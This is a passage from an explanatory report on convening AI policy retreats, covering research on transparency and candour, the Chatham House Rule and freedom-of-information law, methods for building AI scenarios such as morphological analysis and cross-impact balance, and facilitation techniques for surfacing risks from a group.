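The researchers concluded that publication made newcomers prepare more and also conform more. To find out which effect mattered more, they measured how much colleagues later took up the topics each member had raised. After the change, newcomers had more influence on their colleagues, including Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of open disagreement.

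Both results are weaker than they may sound. Hansen and colleagues found no significant effect when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent in their newcomer comparison, and their own measure changed little for the committee as a whole. When they tested October 1990 as a false date for the change, newcomers' use of numbers in the prepared discussion seemed to rise by a similar amount. That estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and the researchers attributed it to noise, but it makes the 48% figure less convincing. Influence over what colleagues talk about also doesn't show that a member was right.

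Iaryczower and colleagues looked directly at whether members were right. They built a model of how members weigh evidence, policy preferences and reputation, and fitted it to FOMC data from 1970 to 2008. They estimate that publication reduced dissent but made correct recommendations more likely overall, though less likely in booms and more likely in recessions. The main reason was that members suppressed their policy biases to look competent and impartial. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate, so this result depends on the model's assumptions, but it seriously challenges the idea that less dissent means worse advice.

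A laboratory experiment points the other way. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, gave members of small committees private clues of varying quality and rewarded them for appearing competent. The members discussed the clues and then voted. In one condition, outsiders saw only the group's decision; in another, they also saw individual votes; in a third, they saw the discussion as well. Transparency made members share and combine their information less well, although they revealed more of it than the theory predicted. Fehrler and Hughes controlled the information and knew the right answer, which nobody can do at a central bank. But their subjects did not have weeks to prepare, so the main benefit of transparency that Hansen and colleagues found had little chance to appear.

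### How far this applies to AI retreats

FOMC members attend eight scheduled meetings a year, have large research staffs and vote on a decision that takes effect at once. A retreat guest may attend only once, with little preparation, and make no decisions. Publication probably encourages less preparation at a retreat, because guests have less time to prepare and less at stake. The case for confidentiality is therefore stronger at retreats than the central bank results suggest.

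But the Rule also does less than the old FOMC secrecy did. It hides a speaker's identity from outsiders, and many of the people a guest fears are in the room. A junior official may not want to contradict her minister, and a company researcher may not want to admit a failure in front of a rival or a possible future employer. The Rule doesn't help either of them, and anonymous written answers, as in the Delphi method of collecting expert estimates in rounds, would help them more.

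The finding about bias may apply best to retreats. A company employee who argues against regulation at a closed retreat does not have to defend the argument in public. If he expected his remarks to be published, he might drop the weakest self-serving claims, much as FOMC members seem to have suppressed their own leanings. He might also stop mentioning problems at his company. Which effect is larger probably depends on the session. Confidentiality is more useful when the group wants admissions and unpopular ideas than when it is drafting recommendations.

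Conveners could copy a practice from the Bank of England. According to Hansen and colleagues, its Monetary Policy Committee came to debate freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. A two-day retreat could use the Chatham House Rule on the first day and ask each guest for a short signed statement at the end of the second. The Rule can already cover part of a meeting, so its wording would not need to change. The signed statements would give a government a record of which advice each guest was willing to endorse by name.

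### The costs, and what defenders reply

Because the Chatham House Rule forbids participants to name the source of a claim, people outside the room cannot check the claim with that source or ask what they stood to gain. At the OECD meeting in June 2024, one participant remarked that large technology companies often drive discussion of human-level AI to secure funding. The speaker might have been an academic who had studied the companies' fundraising, an employee who had seen this happen or a campaigner who assumed it, and the remark would deserve very different weight in each case. The participant may well have spoken only because of the confidentiality, since the group included people from those companies.

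Unattributed claims can also seem better supported than they are. If three guests repeat the same prediction to a minister without naming its source, as the rule requires, the minister cannot tell that they all heard it from one researcher.

The Rule also makes participants' interests harder to see. Outsiders could trace the Canberra guests' ties to Minderoo only because their names were published, which a strict reading of the Rule would forbid. Closed meetings also help lobbyists and other organised interests in ways that have little to do with informing governments. Resources for the Future says that participants have found the Rule useful for mapping where other organisations stand and adjusting their own strategies "for greater effect".

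The penalties for breaking the Rule are light. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks it and refuse to invite a non-member back. It accepts no responsibility for breaches at other people's events, and in 2001 it acknowledged that some organisations have no sanctions, so the Rule depends on people seeing it as morally binding. The Rule also protects speakers less as the meeting grows. If each guest independently has a 1% chance of naming a speaker to a journalist, the chance of at least one leak is 26% for a retreat of 30 and 84% for one of 180, roughly the size of the 2025 Ashby Workshops. The 1% is invented, but whatever the true figure is, a leak is more likely at the larger meeting, so a sensible guest will say less there.

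Defenders of the rule reasonably answer the point about checking by saying that a retreat should produce leads, not evidence. An official who hears that models can automate an attack can ask a government laboratory to test it, and then it no longer matters who said it. This works for technical claims that somebody else can test, but much less well for claims about a company's intentions or for predictions that depend on the speaker's judgement.

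Defenders of confidential retreats also argue that, without them, the same discussions would realistically happen in private phone calls rather than public hearings. Some evidence for this comes from the FOMC, where Greenspan visited other governors individually before meetings to explain his views. These visits don't explain the results of Hansen and colleagues, who found stronger effects when they left the governors out, but the visits do show how easily discussion can move elsewhere. A retreat at least exposes a company's claims to critics who can answer them. That is a strong reason to hold the discussion under the Rule, but it does little to justify hiding the guest list or the guests' financial interests, which a convener can publish without revealing who said what.

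### When the law overrides the promise

Participants' promises of confidentiality do not exempt a public body from the law. In the United Kingdom, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to information held by public authorities, including ministries and most universities, but does not normally cover private think tanks. People can therefore request an official's notes from a retreat or the files of a university that hosted it.

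A department that wants to withhold notes must rely on one of the Act's exemptions, and the Chatham House Rule is not one of them. Section 41 covers information the department obtained from outsiders, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could take to court. This is difficult to argue for the substance of a discussion, because the participants all agreed that anyone present could use it, but it may be easier to argue for the speakers' names. Section 36 covers information whose disclosure would be likely to inhibit free and frank advice or discussion, in the reasonable opinion of a designated senior person, who in a government department is usually a minister. The department must then weigh the public interest in disclosure.

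British tribunals have been sceptical of the general claim that disclosure destroys candour. In 2007 the Information Tribunal ordered the education department to release minutes of senior meetings about school budgets, which the *Evening Standard* had requested. The tribunal expected civil servants to have the courage to keep giving frank advice. In *Davies v Information Commissioner and the Cabinet Office* (2019), the Upper Tribunal said that decision-makers should treat claims of a "chilling effect" with caution and look for evidence. A department has a better case for withholding records while it is still working on the policy than after it has announced a decision.

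Whether American law requires a meeting to be open depends largely on who set it up. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that a federal agency establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice, if they include people from outside the government. Such a group needs a charter, a fairly balanced membership and advance public notice of its meetings. The meetings are normally open, and the minutes must record who attended. An agency can close a meeting for specified reasons, such as the discussion of classified material, but the participants' preference for the Chatham House Rule is not one of them.

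Most retreats probably fall outside the Act. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court read "utilized" narrowly, and later courts have asked whether an agency manages or controls the group. An agency would not usually manage or control a retreat that a private foundation organises and pays for, even if officials from six agencies attended. Federal regulations also exclude meetings at which officials seek advice from each person individually rather than from the group. An agency that holds its own retreat therefore takes a legal risk if it asks outside guests to vote on joint recommendations, and a much smaller one if it collects their separate opinions.

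The European Commission's 2016 rules on expert groups require it to publish each group's members, agendas and minutes in a public register, along with declarations of interests from experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Commission can withhold material on grounds such as privacy or commercial secrecy. The rules apply to groups that the Commission expects to meet more than once, such as the 52-member AI group it appointed in 2018, so they don't cover a single retreat. But the EU's general law on access to documents still covers notes that Commission staff bring back from one.

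In the invitation, conveners should therefore promise only that they will not name speakers and will ask guests to do the same. They cannot guarantee that nobody will find out who said what, because some of the bodies represented may have to release their notes. Before the retreat, they should tell guests which bodies these are.

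## Building the scenarios

Once the convener has a question and a guest list, somebody has to write the futures that the guests will discuss. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. List the drivers, meaning the factors that could shape how AI develops and what it does to the country.
2. Rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
3. Define the states that each remaining driver could be in by the end of the period.
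4. Combine the states.
5. Remove combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Select a few of those that remain.
7. Write each one up as a narrative.

### Choosing the drivers

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works for the British government's chief scientific adviser, built its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to have them ready for that November's AI Safety Summit. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team began with 27 uncertainties, from limits on computing power to public sentiment. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose course is unknown: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use and geopolitics. More than 70 experts contributed through workshops and reviews.

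A driver that matters but is fairly predictable belongs in the background of every scenario. GO-Science assumed in all of its scenarios, for example, that the best models would keep improving over the next few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier.

Organizers can rank the drivers by having guests score each one from 1 to 5 for importance and again for uncertainty. It is better to set a minimum for each score than to add the two together. Suppose "models improve next year" gets 5 for importance and 1 for uncertainty, while "the price of household robots" gets 2 and 4. Both total six, even though the first is nearly certain and the second hardly matters.

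The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also considered how drivers affect one another. According to its account of its method, it started with 25 drivers and kept nine. It dropped "upstream" drivers, such as a global recession, which matter mainly because they affect something else on the list, and "downstream" ones, such as job losses, which mostly follow from the others. This stops a team from counting the same thing twice, but it also means that job losses, probably an employment minister's main concern, no longer help to define the scenarios. GO-Science, by contrast, made labour displacement a critical uncertainty of its own when it updated its set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), because reviewers' comments led the team to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to jobs.

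### The two-axis grid

The simplest way to combine drivers is to pick two, give each two states and cross them in a two-by-two grid. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses the pace of AI progress (exponential or incremental) with the readiness of the workforce (widespread or limited). Exponential progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if readiness is widespread and "The Age of Displacement" if it is limited. Incremental progress leads to the "Co-Pilot Economy" if readiness is widespread and "Stalled Progress" if it is limited.

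A group can build such a grid in an afternoon and remember it for years. But the grid describes the future along only two axes, and the choice of axes shapes the advice. The Forum put workforce readiness on one axis, and its recommendations to businesses include aligning technology with talent strategies and anticipating talent needs. If that axis had been who controls the best AI systems, the same people might have given advice about suppliers. The four scenarios that Wack found tidy but useless at Shell also came from crossing two uncertainties.

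### Morphological analysis and the first British set

Morphological analysis allows more drivers. The team lists every combination of the drivers' states and strikes out the inconsistent ones. The number of combinations is the product of the number of states for each driver, so it grows quickly as drivers are added.

GO-Science gave each of its five critical uncertainties two extreme states for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. Safety, for example, ran from systems whose safeguards keep pace with their abilities to systems that people put in charge of critical services too early. GO-Science called using only two states an "unrealistically binary simplification" and restored detail when it wrote the narratives.

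The team then checked whether each state could be true in 2030 together with each state of the other uncertainties. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of states (2 × 2), so the team had 40 combinations to judge.

Striking out one cell removes a quarter of the 32 combinations. Suppose a team decides that high capability cannot go with low use, because people would surely use such powerful systems. The other three uncertainties can each take either state, so the decision removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the team also strikes out unsafe AI with strong international cooperation, it removes only six more, because two of the eight combinations with that pair have already gone. That leaves 18. Each decision is open to dispute, and the 2026 British report accepts that high capability could coexist with low adoption.

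With only 32 combinations, judging 40 cells is more work than reading through the list. But it makes the team apply each judgement to every scenario, so they cannot reject a pairing in a scenario they dislike and allow it in one they like.

GO-Science's check left 13 combinations. Its methodology chapter does not list the pairs it ruled out, so outsiders cannot challenge those exclusions. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and interesting, so an expert could sensibly vote for a scenario she thought unlikely. The five chosen became "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints".

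GO-Science also left out any new action by the British government, as is usual for scenarios meant for testing policies, and deliberately avoided largely benign futures. If the five scenarios suggest that AI will go badly without government action, that is partly because GO-Science excluded futures in which it goes well. GO-Science says that better futures are plausible, and that most of the experts it spoke to thought policy would be needed to reach them.

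### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended under the Chatham House Rule. The scenarios described in *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, come from a background paper that participants received in advance. Participants therefore seem to have spent the day on scenarios the organisers had already chosen, whereas the Mont Fleur team wrote its own.

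The organisers used three uncertainties:

- Capability in 2030, with five paths. AI stalls near today's level, reaches a plateau, continues to improve fast, accelerates to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human level at most or all cognitive tasks), or grows exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI, far beyond human level).
- Controllability, with two levels. Users can reliably make AI systems do what they intend, or they cannot.
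- Actors at the frontier, with three structures. There are many developers with similar systems, a few (such as one each in the United States and China), or a single one with an unassailable lead.

That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. A full check by pairs would cover 5 × 2 = 10 cells for capability and controllability, 5 × 3 = 15 for capability and actors, and 2 × 3 = 6 for controllability and actors, or 31 in all. The organisers instead reduced the 30 with a set of selection rules, and published their reasons:

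- Prefer the more extreme scenarios, especially those with faster progress, because they are harder to deal with and people usually neglect them.
- Treat the plateau and fast paths as similar, because nobody living through a plateau could be sure that it would last.
- Skip AGI and go straight to ASI, on the view that AGI would be a brief stage. Developers could run many copies of a human-level system at high speed and soon reach the next level.
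- For the stall and fast paths, use only the controllable versions. Weaker systems are easier to control, and people adopt controllable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse.
- Include controllable ASI, although human control of it "seems highly unlikely", because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

Five scenarios came through.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can users control it? | Developers |
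|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Yes | Many |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many computer tasks, but is short of AGI | Mostly | Many, at different speeds |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Yes | Two or more |
| Hyperpower | ASI | Yes | One |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | No | One or more |

Only the point about weaker systems being easier to control resembles a test of consistency. The other rules mostly concern what is useful or neglected, so the table does not show which scenarios the organisers thought impossible or likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt the central assumption of three of the five. They describe a stall as highly unrealistic given recent trends and consider controllable ASI very unlikely. Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but this does not imply a 60% chance of it.

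The preference for extremes is reasonable in security planning. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI within five years would oblige governments to have plans. That is a reason to include such scenarios, but not to leave out more ordinary ones. The rules removed all 12 combinations in which AI is uncontrollable but falls short of superintelligence. One of those could be a world of mediocre AI agents that nobody can fully trust, which might well trouble a security service before 2030. "Precarious Precipice" touches on this danger but starts by assuming that control has greatly improved. The 2026 British set does include such a future in "Open Frontier", where progress slows and rogue systems still cause service outages.

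### Larger tables and a published set of reasons

Checking by pairs saves a lot of work once there are hundreds of combinations. CFG gave each of its nine drivers two states, and the British update scores six critical uncertainties on scales from 1 to 5.

| Scenario set | States for each uncertainty | Combinations | Cells in a pair check | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 5, 2, 3 | 30 | 31 | 5 |
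| GO-Science, first set | 2 each for 5 | 32 | 40 | 5 |
| CFG | 2 each for 9 | 512 | 144 | 5 |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 5 each for 6 | 15,625 | 375 | 5 |

At two minutes per cell, checking the first British set would take 80 minutes, and checking the 2026 set would take twelve and a half hours. The 2026 methodology chapter says the team used the same method as before, together with research and expert judgement, but does not say how many combinations the team examined or ruled out.

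CFG was much more open. It worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and defined most of its drivers precisely. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. It then tested pairs and triplets of states, and its account sets out four exclusions:

- AI cannot automate its own research, and nobody knows how to keep very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals. CFG considered alignment less critical in such a world, because the systems would be weaker.
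- The United States and China are in an all-out AI race, but AI cannot automate its own research. CFG thought this unrealistic.
- Powerful models are free for anyone to download, and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG did not consider this unlikely. It wanted to concentrate on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and there is no international agreement on AI safety. CFG assumed that these could not all be true.

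Together these exclusions cut 512 combinations to 210. The last one holds only if the company that is a year ahead of everyone is American, and therefore a year ahead of China. CFG's definitions also allow that company to be Chinese, so the rule removes, perhaps by accident, the future in which China gains a long lead. The exclusion about downloadable models also seems to contain a mistake, because the code printed beside it stands for failed safeguards, the opposite of the written explanation. Readers can find these problems only because CFG published its reasons, and other teams should publish theirs too.

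The team at CFG, a think tank, then grouped similar combinations and decided which were "must-haves", which left about ten storylines. It revised some of them after feedback from outside reviewers. For example, CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and it added an ending in which the rivalry continues. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five scenarios, which CFG chose partly to provoke thought.

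### Cross-impact balance

Checking by pairs treats two states as either compatible or not. Cross-impact balance, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, asks how strongly each state pushes the others. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give a clear statement of it. Experts score the effect of each state on every state of the other drivers, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly supports). For a scenario z, the total support for state l of driver j is

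θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j), summed over every other driver i,

where C(i → j) is the score for the effect of driver i's state in that scenario on state l of driver j. A scenario is consistent if every driver is in the state with the most support, with ties allowed.

Suppose a group scoring influences on AI adoption gives fast progress +2 for high adoption and −2 for low adoption, and gives public distrust −1 for high adoption and +1 for low adoption. In a scenario with fast progress and a distrustful public, high adoption totals 2 − 1 = 1 and low adoption totals −2 + 1 = −1, so only high adoption is consistent. If the group had scored distrust as −3 and +3, the totals would be −1 and +1, and only low adoption would be consistent. The group then runs the same test on progress and trust.

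This method can show when several weak pressures together outweigh a strong one, which a check by pairs cannot. But the scores are opinions, and as the example shows, changing one can reverse the result. Ross and Ross add that a scenario can pass the test and still not make sense as a story.

The method also takes a lot of time. Influence can run in both directions, so the method needs twice as many judgements as a check by pairs. The 2026 British scales would need 750 scores, which would take twelve and a half hours at a minute each.

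### A panel of experts played by one AI system

Ross and Ross tried giving this work to an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Their test case was Germany's energy transition up to 2050, with 15 drivers of three states each, which required 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. The model played all five experts on a panel, covering fields such as regulation, technology and public behaviour. The experts were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to settle on one answer for each item and rate the panel's confidence in it.

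The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they added shocks and varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel had been less sure. Next, the model played the roles of ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and civil society, who chose one of four candidate pathways. Finally, it played the roles of three modelling experts, who turned the chosen pathway into figures such as carbon prices.

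The stakeholders chose a path to net-zero emissions with little hydrogen, in which climate policy tightens only in 2045. Neither the net-zero outcome nor the date is much of a finding, because the panel had instructions to prefer pathways that reached net zero by 2050, and the 2045 tightening came from a random draw in that simulation.

The trial shows that an AI system can complete the whole procedure and leave a record. Ross and Ross say it can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and they have published transcripts of more than 250,000 words. Few human panels leave anything comparable. But Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so nobody knows whether the scores are as good as those of real experts. One of the two works at Google, which makes the model. The five characters are all played by one model and share its training and probably its blind spots,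 so for finding neglected risks they are closer to 30 guests from one professional network than to five independent experts. Ross and Ross suggest using different AI models for the different experts, which might help a little.

For now, the most sensible way to use an AI system at a retreat is probably to have it fill in the whole table, then ask the guests to correct it. To limit anchoring, guests should score a sample of cells before they see the AI's answers. Comparing their scores with the AI's would also provide some of the missing evidence.

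### One axis instead of several

The OECD avoided most of this combining. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, vary only how far AI capabilities advance. They drew on published research, expert interviews, standard foresight methods and the extrapolation of past trends, using information up to October 2025. They describe four scenarios for 2030:

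- Progress stalls. AI quickly does many tasks that would take a person hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- Progress slows. AI handles clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days.
- Progress continues. AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

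Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Each scenario also has two variants that allow for uneven progress, with names like "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The OECD describes twelve of the almost two million profiles that the nine scales allow.

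The OECD's four scenarios vary along a single axis, AI progress, which makes them easier to compare with measurements of real systems. There are also no combinations of factors to check for consistency, so a consistency rule can't remove an awkward future. But the scenarios include little about who owns the AI, whether it is safe or who loses their job. The OECD treats regulation, public opinion and geopolitics mainly as factors that could speed up or slow progress. A government could start with these four scenarios and add the uncertainties that matter for its own decision.

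Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assign no probabilities. CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it, and GO-Science put them outside the scope of its 2026 report. appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, a German set, gives probabilities, including 5% for a plateau and 50% for continued progress at the current pace. Readers can disagree with those numbers, but they will not assume that every scenario is equally likely.

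These projects also share people. CFG's list of the experts it consulted includes Cass-Beggs and da Mota, and CFG credits Hobbs and Docherty with individual contributions. Cass-Beggs was head of strategic foresight at the OECD before joining CIGI. Because of this overlap, agreement between the sets of scenarios, such as treating the pace of progress as a central uncertainty, is weaker evidence than it looks.

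### Writing the narratives

A row of states is hard to discuss, so the last step is to turn each row into a story. GO-Science goes through its critical uncertainties one at a time and ends with an outlook to 2040. CFG tells its stories year by year, because the strategic situation in AI can change within a single year. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate the assumptions from their consequences, so readers can easily see what they have to accept, and then add a short narrative.

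Writers have to invent a route to the end state, and guests may argue about the route. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, a market correction in 2028 hurts many start-ups, though the scenario's scores don't require one. A guest who finds the correction implausible may reject the whole scenario, even though AI could slow down for other reasons.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute about detailed AI scenarios. Supporters rightly say that the detail forces critics to identify the step they doubt, but sceptics are also right that a chain of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole.

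Writers can reduce the problem by giving several possible causes for the same outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reproduces the OECD's scenarios, lists four possible causes of a stall: diminishing returns from larger training runs and more powerful reasoning systems, limited access to computing power or other inputs, a fall in investment, and a lack of major breakthroughs in algorithms. If each had an independent 10% chance of stopping progress, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, compared with 10% for a scenario that depends on a single cause.

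Writers also need to check each finished scenario against the rules they set at the start. The 2026 British scenarios are meant to exclude any policy intervention by the UK government. But in the most hopeful one, "Augmented Growth", allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed shared safety standards for AI. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that includes the United Kingdom. An official using this scenario to test whether Britain should push for international standards would find that Britain had apparently already helped to agree them.

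### How the axes decide what a retreat can find

GO-Science gives each of its 2026 scenarios a score on every axis. A high score is good on some axes and bad on others. For security, a score of 5 means that AI systems mostly behave as intended and misuse is less severe, while for labour displacement it means that AI mainly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
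|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Because labour displacement has its own axis, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" can have equally capable AI and similar adoption but very different effects on jobs. A department can therefore test an employment policy without assuming that more AI always means fewer jobs.

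Other questions are harder to answer with this set. The most capable AI appears only in "Take-Off", where security and cooperation are both at their lowest. If a policy fails there, officials cannot tell whether the cause was the AI's ability, the loss of control or the arms race. These causes are easier to separate in the Ottawa set, because it includes superintelligence both with and without human control.

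The ends of a scale also limit what scenarios can show. GO-Science's lowest score for capability still means AI that is substantially better than today's, so in none of its scenarios does progress stall, as it does in one of the OECD's. The report's first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. GO-Science has evidence for that view, but the scenarios cannot add to it, because the scale they are built on allows only for increases.

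GO-Science is frank about several of these limits. Its own list includes the following:

- The critical uncertainties do not focus explicitly on social effects such as loneliness, inequality and job satisfaction, although the narratives touch on some of them.
- Shortages of energy, data or computing power could hold back the use of AI in many futures.
- The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. In the table, adoption is never below 4 once capability reaches 3.
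- Public trust could prove to be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads the government to intervene. But government intervention is out of scope.

Suppose a serious accident turns the public against AI in 2027, and Parliament bans AI agents from hospitals and banks. Even expert officials working through the five scenarios might never discuss this, because public trust has no axis of its own and the rules exclude such a ban.

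Adding trust as a seventh axis with five states would raise the number of combinations to 78,125 and still leave out some other important driver. An easier remedy is to give guests a list of the drivers that the team left out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota print such a list and invite readers to vary the scenarios with it. It includes public attitudes, officials' ability to understand AI, and the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. Each small group at a retreat could pick one item and discuss for half an hour how it would change their scenario.

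## Getting risks and opportunities out of the group

In a 90-minute open discussion, 20 people get an average of 4.5 minutes each to speak, and less once the facilitator has explained the task. The minister and the two most confident researchers will probably take far more than that, and some guests will say nothing. If all 20 instead write down ideas silently for ten minutes, the group spends 200 person-minutes on them, more than twice the speaking time in the whole session.

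### Why open discussion loses information

Experiments suggest that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows rather than what only one member knows, which makes the shortage of time matter more.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad points. In some groups every member read everything, and 83% of those groups chose A. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Together, the four members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that others might have facts they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

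Discussion often strengthened the mistaken preference for B. In one version of the experiment with split information, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. The seven groups that chose A all began with at least two members who favoured it.

Stasser and Titus say this happens because people argue for the option they already prefer, and because a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. If each of the k people who know a fact has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − 0.9^k.

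| Guests who know the fact, out of 20 | Chance that it comes up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

This is a serious problem for a retreat, which brings specialists together largely to hear what only one or two of them know. In the earlier guest-list calculation, 30 independent guests had a 45% chance of including someone who sees a risk known to 2% of experts. If a guest who sees it has only a 10% chance of saying so, the chance that the group hears about it falls to about 6%. If a better procedure raised that 10% to 80%, the group's chance would be about 38%. The 10% and 80% are invented, but they illustrate how a convener can invite someone who sees a risk and still not hear about it.

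Later studies support the basic finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these "hidden profile" studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had everything. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

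These experiments are designed to have a right answer, and the participants get all their facts from a sheet of paper. At a retreat, nobody knows in advance which facts matter. But guests know roughly who is an expert in what, and a facilitator can build on this by asking them to introduce themselves with what they know about instead of their job title.

It may also help if some participants have met before. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a crime to solve. When the key clues were split between members, groups that included people who knew each other were more likely to name the right suspect than groups of strangers. This is a reason to hold a dinner on the first evening, and a weaker reason to invite old colleagues, who may all know the same things.

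Groups that brainstorm aloud also come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people who work alone and then pool their lists, with duplicates removed. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that made this comparison, and the people working alone had produced more ideas in 18 of them. In one of their own experiments, they put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when somebody else was speaking. Those who had to wait for their turn produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time.

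Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas combined 20 studies in 1991 and also found that talking groups produced fewer ideas and fewer good ones, with bigger losses in larger groups. They attributed the losses more to nervousness about being watched than to waiting to speak. Writing in silence avoids both problems, so a facilitator doesn't have to know which one matters more.

### A 90-minute session for 20 guests

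Suppose the guests are working on a scenario for 2030 in which AI can do a month's professional work on a computer, as in one of the OECD's four. The facilitator asks what this could mean for the country's hospitals and takes five minutes to explain the task. The rest of the session could go as follows:

1. Silent writing, 10 minutes. Each guest writes one idea per card, without a name. Six cards each makes 120.
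2. Round-robin, 20 minutes. At four tables of five, guests take turns to read out one card each until the cards run out. Others may ask what a card means but not whether it is right. A table has 30 cards, so each gets 40 seconds.
3. Clustering, 15 minutes. The tables put their cards on one wall, group those that make the same point and give each group a name.
4. Private ranking, 10 minutes. Each guest picks the five most important items and gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, without seeing anyone else's scores.
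5. Open discussion, 30 minutes, starting with the items that the scores single out.

This is close to the nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970. Conveners can also have participants start writing before the meeting. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 research review, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

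Grouping similar cards can undo much of the benefit. The size of a group mostly reflects how many people already had the idea, yet fourteen cards about patient privacy can draw attention away from a single card about a shared fault in the software that sets drug doses. The facilitator should therefore keep each card that stands alone on the ballot as a separate item, rather than folding it into a vaguer heading.

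Adding up the scores causes a similar problem. If all 20 guests give patient privacy 2 points, it gets 40. If the four guests who understand hospital software give the dosing fault 5 points each and nobody else picks it, it gets 20. The facilitator should therefore discuss both the items with the highest totals and those that a few people put first. The group is most likely to learn something from the second kind. A high score shows that guests think an item is worth their attention, but it is weak evidence of how likely the item is.

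During the open discussion, the facilitator can also appoint a critic, or devil's advocate, to argue against whatever the group seems to be settling on. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the information split among members is more misleading. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing the part. So a facilitator who knows of a real dissenter should ask that person first, and appoint a critic only if there is no such dissenter. A junior official whose minister is in the room is a bad choice for either role.

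### Pre-mortems and the 30% claim

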